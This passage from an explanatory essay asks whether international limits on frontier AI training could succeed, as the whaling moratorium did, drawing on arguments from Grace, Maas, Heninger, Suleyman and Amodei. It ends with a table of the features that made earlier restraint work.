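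The opponents of limits on AI are far stronger than the whaling industry ever was. They include several of the world's most valuable companies, their shareholders and a president who treats American leadership in AI as a national achievement. Over time, a limit could create its own defenders, much as the whaling moratorium helped whale-watching businesses. The obvious candidates are workers whose jobs would be threatened by advanced AI, since they have more at stake than an ordinary voter.

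Exceptions would be hard to police for the same reason research whaling was. Permitted and forbidden training runs use the same chips, and a developer could split a large run into several smaller ones and combine the results. A company might accept a limit that exempts the models it already sells. Governments would probably also want an exemption for their armed forces, but that would leave some of the most dangerous uses outside the limit.

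### Whether the comparison holds

In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas uses history to argue that restraint should be taken seriously. AI itself has been neglected at times. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", and early investment in other methods may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. Both cases suggest that progress in AI depends on where people put their money, though neither was a decision to avoid danger.

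Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people give up on restraint too quickly. In her view a race is worth winning only if the winner can enjoy the prize. Suppose that building superintelligence first brings a gain G but carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe with a loss L. It is then a bad bet if

0.1 × L > 0.9 × G

which means if the catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as the prize is good. Human extinction would surely qualify for most people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has himself called a 10 per cent risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", as Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026).

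Jeffrey Heninger, who did AI Impacts' case studies, thinks ordinary regulation might be enough. Costly safety rules stalled American nuclear construction for decades while the rest of the economy kept growing, and this did not require a police state.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, draws the opposite conclusion from this history in *The Coming Wave* (2023), arguing that technologies with many uses nearly always spread. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He has a financial interest in that conclusion, since his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, but the argument does not depend on his motives. If a rival will build superintelligence anyway and run the same risk, a country that abstains gives up G and still faces L. Grace's inequality therefore supports restraint only for someone whose abstention lowers the total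 risk.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether rivals would also hold back, and whether each could check that the others were doing so. The United States and China have not begun to negotiate on either question in their dialogue.

Maas grants that AI lacks several features that helped earlier restraint. Abandoned technologies often took a long time to develop, with uncertain results and no profitable uses along the way, and a single institution often controlled them. Many organisations build AI, and AI companies earn money from every intermediate model. Korzekwa adds that the dangers of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, so a ban that most countries obey removes most of the danger. If one powerful AI system could endanger everyone, the same level of compliance would not be enough.

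The table assumes a limit on frontier training or superintelligence. A ban on all AI would do worse on nearly every row.

| Feature | Does AI share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low forgone value | Absent | Revenue, investment and military value are all large, though older models are a substitute for many civilian uses |
| Founding shock | Partly shared | The 2026 break-ins changed company conduct, but Congress passed no law in response |
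| Moral taboo | Partly shared | Much of the public is wary, but the profession rewards people who build frontier models |
| Rules that are hard to lift | Absent | Companies can drop their own pledges, the White House accord has no legal force and the treaties are only drafts |
| Verification | Partly shared | Large data centres are visible, but their purpose is hard to check and anyone can copy a finished model |
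| Workable exceptions | Partly shared | A cap can spare existing models, but permitted and forbidden training look alike |
| Organised defenders | Partly shared | Campaigners, scientists and some politicians want limits, against much richer opponents |
| Loss of capacity | Absent | Algorithms, chips and open models keep improving the means of breaking a ban, unless it also stops chip production |
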